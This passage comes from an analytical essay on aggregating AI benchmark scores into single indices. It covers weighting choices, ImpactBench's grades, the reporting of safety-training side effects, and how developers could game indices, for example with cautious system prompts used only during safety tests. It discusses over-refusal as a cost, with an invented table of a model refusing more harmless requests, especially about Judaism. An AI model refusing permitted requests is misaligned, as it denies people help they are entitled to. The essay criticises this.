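Luna fell from second to fourth and Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second, but less than a point separates these two and Grok under the second method. The same five models stayed at the top throughout.

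Neither method is neutral. If every conversation counts equally, two benchmarks account for more than half of the result, because they supply 183 of the 349 metrics for harmful behaviour. Weighting every benchmark equally instead gives a benchmark with one such metric as much influence as one with 109.

The weights probably mattered less here because the models ranked in a similar order on most of the benchmarks. If the models ranked in the same order on every score, no choice of weights could change the combined ranking. A combined ranking that changes a lot with the weights is therefore a sign that the properties conflict across the models tested.

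The scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were both among the models tested, but GPT-5.6 Luna was also the judge and Claude Sonnet 5 also played the users, so either could have had an advantage. In a review by outside experts, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. The experts often disagreed with one another, most of all about whether a chatbot had helped someone learn step by step.

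MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that it imposes no single weighting and leaves readers to focus on what matters to them. But its "AI Nutrition Label", a one-page summary of each model, puts an overall grade at the top. Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71, and Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. These scores match an average that counts every conversation equally. Helpful behaviour, one of the two kinds measured, then gets 57% of the weight because it has more metrics. If the benchmarks were weighted equally, and the two kinds of behaviour were too, both models would score about 0.654 and get the same grade.

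### What to publish for each intervention

Ranking finished models does not show what an intervention cost. For that, a developer should publish the gain on the target, the change on every other dimension with its uncertainty, and the result for the worst-affected group. No standard format exists, but a report on one round of safety training could look like this invented example, in percent:

| Measure | Before | After | Change (95% interval) | Worst-affected group |
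|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined (target) | 80 | 90 | +10 (+8 to +12) | Requests in Hindi: +2 |
| Harmless requests answered | 95 | 91 | −4 (−6 to −2) | Questions about Judaism: −12 |
| Private details withheld | 70 | 71 | +1 (−3 to +5) | Private individuals: −2 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 60 | 60 | 0 (−2 to +2) | Medical questions: −3 |

An equally weighted index would rise from 76.25 to 78, which would look like progress. The table shows that the model now refuses more harmless requests, and that these refusals affect one group much more than others. It also shows that the privacy result is compatible with a loss of three points, so the developer can't claim that privacy is unharmed.

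The scores before and after matter as well as the difference between them. Siu and colleagues report side effects in raw points, since dividing by the room for improvement would make a one-point change from 99 look as big as a 100-point change from 0. That is sensible for most purposes, but a fall from 99 to 98 can mean twice as many failures, and readers need to know that if the failures are instructions for making weapons. Siu and colleagues also publish the change on each test, which is necessary because a single entanglement figure doesn't show whether a score rose or fell.

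Results for the worst-affected group matter because an average can move the other way. In ImpactBench, the chatbots avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with teenagers than with adults. Yet they were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try on their own, and 20 points less likely to give them emotional support without encouraging dependence.

These gaps could also be partly luck. Each metric had only 30 conversations per age group, so the larger gap amounts to eight conversations, and some gaps of that size would appear by chance among 809 metrics. Picking out the worst group always has this problem. If an intervention affected ten groups equally and each estimate had a standard error of two points, the worst group would still typically look about three points worse than average. The earlier precautions against false alarms therefore apply to groups too, and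 a developer should report how many groups it checked.

### Who should choose the weights and floors

Different people can reasonably make different parts of this decision. If an over-cautious chatbot mainly annoys a company's own staff, the company can decide how much that matters. But if the chatbot leaks customers' data, the harm falls on people who had no say in choosing it. The company has an incentive to give that harm too little weight, so a regulator or another body that represents the customers should set the minimum standard for privacy.

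Benchmark developers are poorly placed to settle such questions for everyone. *aiXamine* describes its weights as one reasonable choice and lets users substitute their own. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results, because it is easy to find weights that favour a particular model. In the earlier example, B beats D only if safety has more than a third of the weight, so a company selling D could easily justify a weight of 30% and put its model ahead of B.

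Minimum scores and weights also work well together. A regulator could set minimums for safety and privacy, and buyers could then apply their own weights to the models that pass.

### Ways to game an index

Once an index affects sales, developers have a reason to raise their score in whichever way is easiest. A model that refuses more will often do better on tests of safety, privacy and stereotypes. In an equally weighted index, small gains on all three can offset a large rise in over-refusal, as in the earlier HELM Safety example.

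Floors give developers a reason to resubmit, because a model just below the floor can pass by chance. A model that truly declines 89% of harmful requests has roughly a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90% on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts. If a developer submits five near-identical versions, at least one will probably pass. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the floor would make this much harder.

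A developer could also use different settings for different tests, such as a cautious system prompt for the safety tests and a permissive one for the rest. No single configuration would produce all of the resulting scores, so an index should require the same settings throughout. In a rank-based index, releasing another model can change the order of the others.

Benchmarks that accept outside contributions can also give more influence to people who contribute many metrics. This happens in ImpactBench, which invites experts to propose metrics, when every conversation counts equally. The team checks submissions, which helps, but capping each contributor's share of the total weight would protect the result better.

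### Whether to publish a single score

Most people will not read a table of nine scores with confidence intervals. A single number lets them compare models quickly and follow progress from year to year. The investor Vinod Khosla argues on the website of MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* that legislators cannot make intelligent choices without something like the benchmark's label. Publishing an overall score and its formula at least lets people criticise the weights, whereas without one, buyers will make up their own weights and companies will advertise whichever score suits them.

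The objection is that a single score hides the trade-offs the benchmark is supposed to reveal. A gain in one property can offset a loss in another without anybody noticing, and the score rewards developers for making that exchange wherever it is easiest. It also implies more precision than the evidence supports, as with the two grades that become equal under different weights.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the separate scores first and give any overall rank as a range. In *aiXamine*, GPT-5 mini would be listed as 1st to 3rd and GPT-4o as 1st to 14th. Readers could quickly see that GPT-5 mini is a fairly safe choice for most purposes, while whether GPT-4o is a good choice depends almost entirely on what they want it for.
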